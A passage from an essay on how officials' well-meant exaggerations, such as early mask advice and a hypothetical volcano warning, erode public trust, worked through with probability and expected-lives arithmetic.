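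It is not clear that anyone lied. Officials also had doubts about the evidence for masks, and they didn't yet know how often people without symptoms passed on the virus. But many people noticed that masks supposedly worked for nurses and not for them. Officials could have said that masks might help a little and that nurses needed them more. Some people would have bought masks anyway, so hospitals might have had fewer. But officials would not have had to persuade the same people in April that masks were worth wearing.

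The effect on trust is harder to judge. Trust in American health authorities fell later in the pandemic, but by then people had also lived through lockdowns, school closures and bitter party politics, so the fall alone doesn't show how much damage the advice on masks did.

A simpler case shows how the damage could happen. Suppose officials on an island announce a 50% chance that a volcano will erupt within a month, when the evidence suggests 10%. They do this five times over several years, and it never erupts. The probability of no eruption in any of those five months would be about 3% if the chance had been 50% each time, and 59% if it had been 10%. Suppose an islander was initially 95% sure that the officials were honest, and thought there was a 5% chance that they were exaggerating in exactly this way. The islander should now be only about 50% sure that they were honest.

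Suppose each exaggerated warning gets 200 more people to leave, all of whom would die in an eruption. If the chance of an eruption is 10%, each warning saves 20 lives on average, so five warnings save 100. But if the chance later rises to 50%, and 1,000 people stay because they no longer believe the officials, the expected loss is 500 lives. The five exaggerations therefore do more harm than good if the chance of that later situation is above 20%. An official who thinks only about the present emergency will ignore this loss, just as the voter ignores the harm her error does to everyone else.

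People who have believed a false warning also can't help correct it. In *Human Evil and Muddled Thinking*, Yudkowsky argues that large-scale deliberate cruelty depends on biases that hide it from people who would otherwise oppose it. He goes too far when he blames stupidity for every great disaster except a few natural ones. But a public that accepts useful falsehoods will find it harder to tell a well-meaning official from one who is hiding his own mistake.

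If the epidemiologist had talked herself into believing that the project had a 40% chance of success, she would not be lying when she told her recruits so. But they would still be giving up ten years of their careers for a project with a 10% chance, and they would have even less opportunity than she did to choose whether to hold the mistaken belief.
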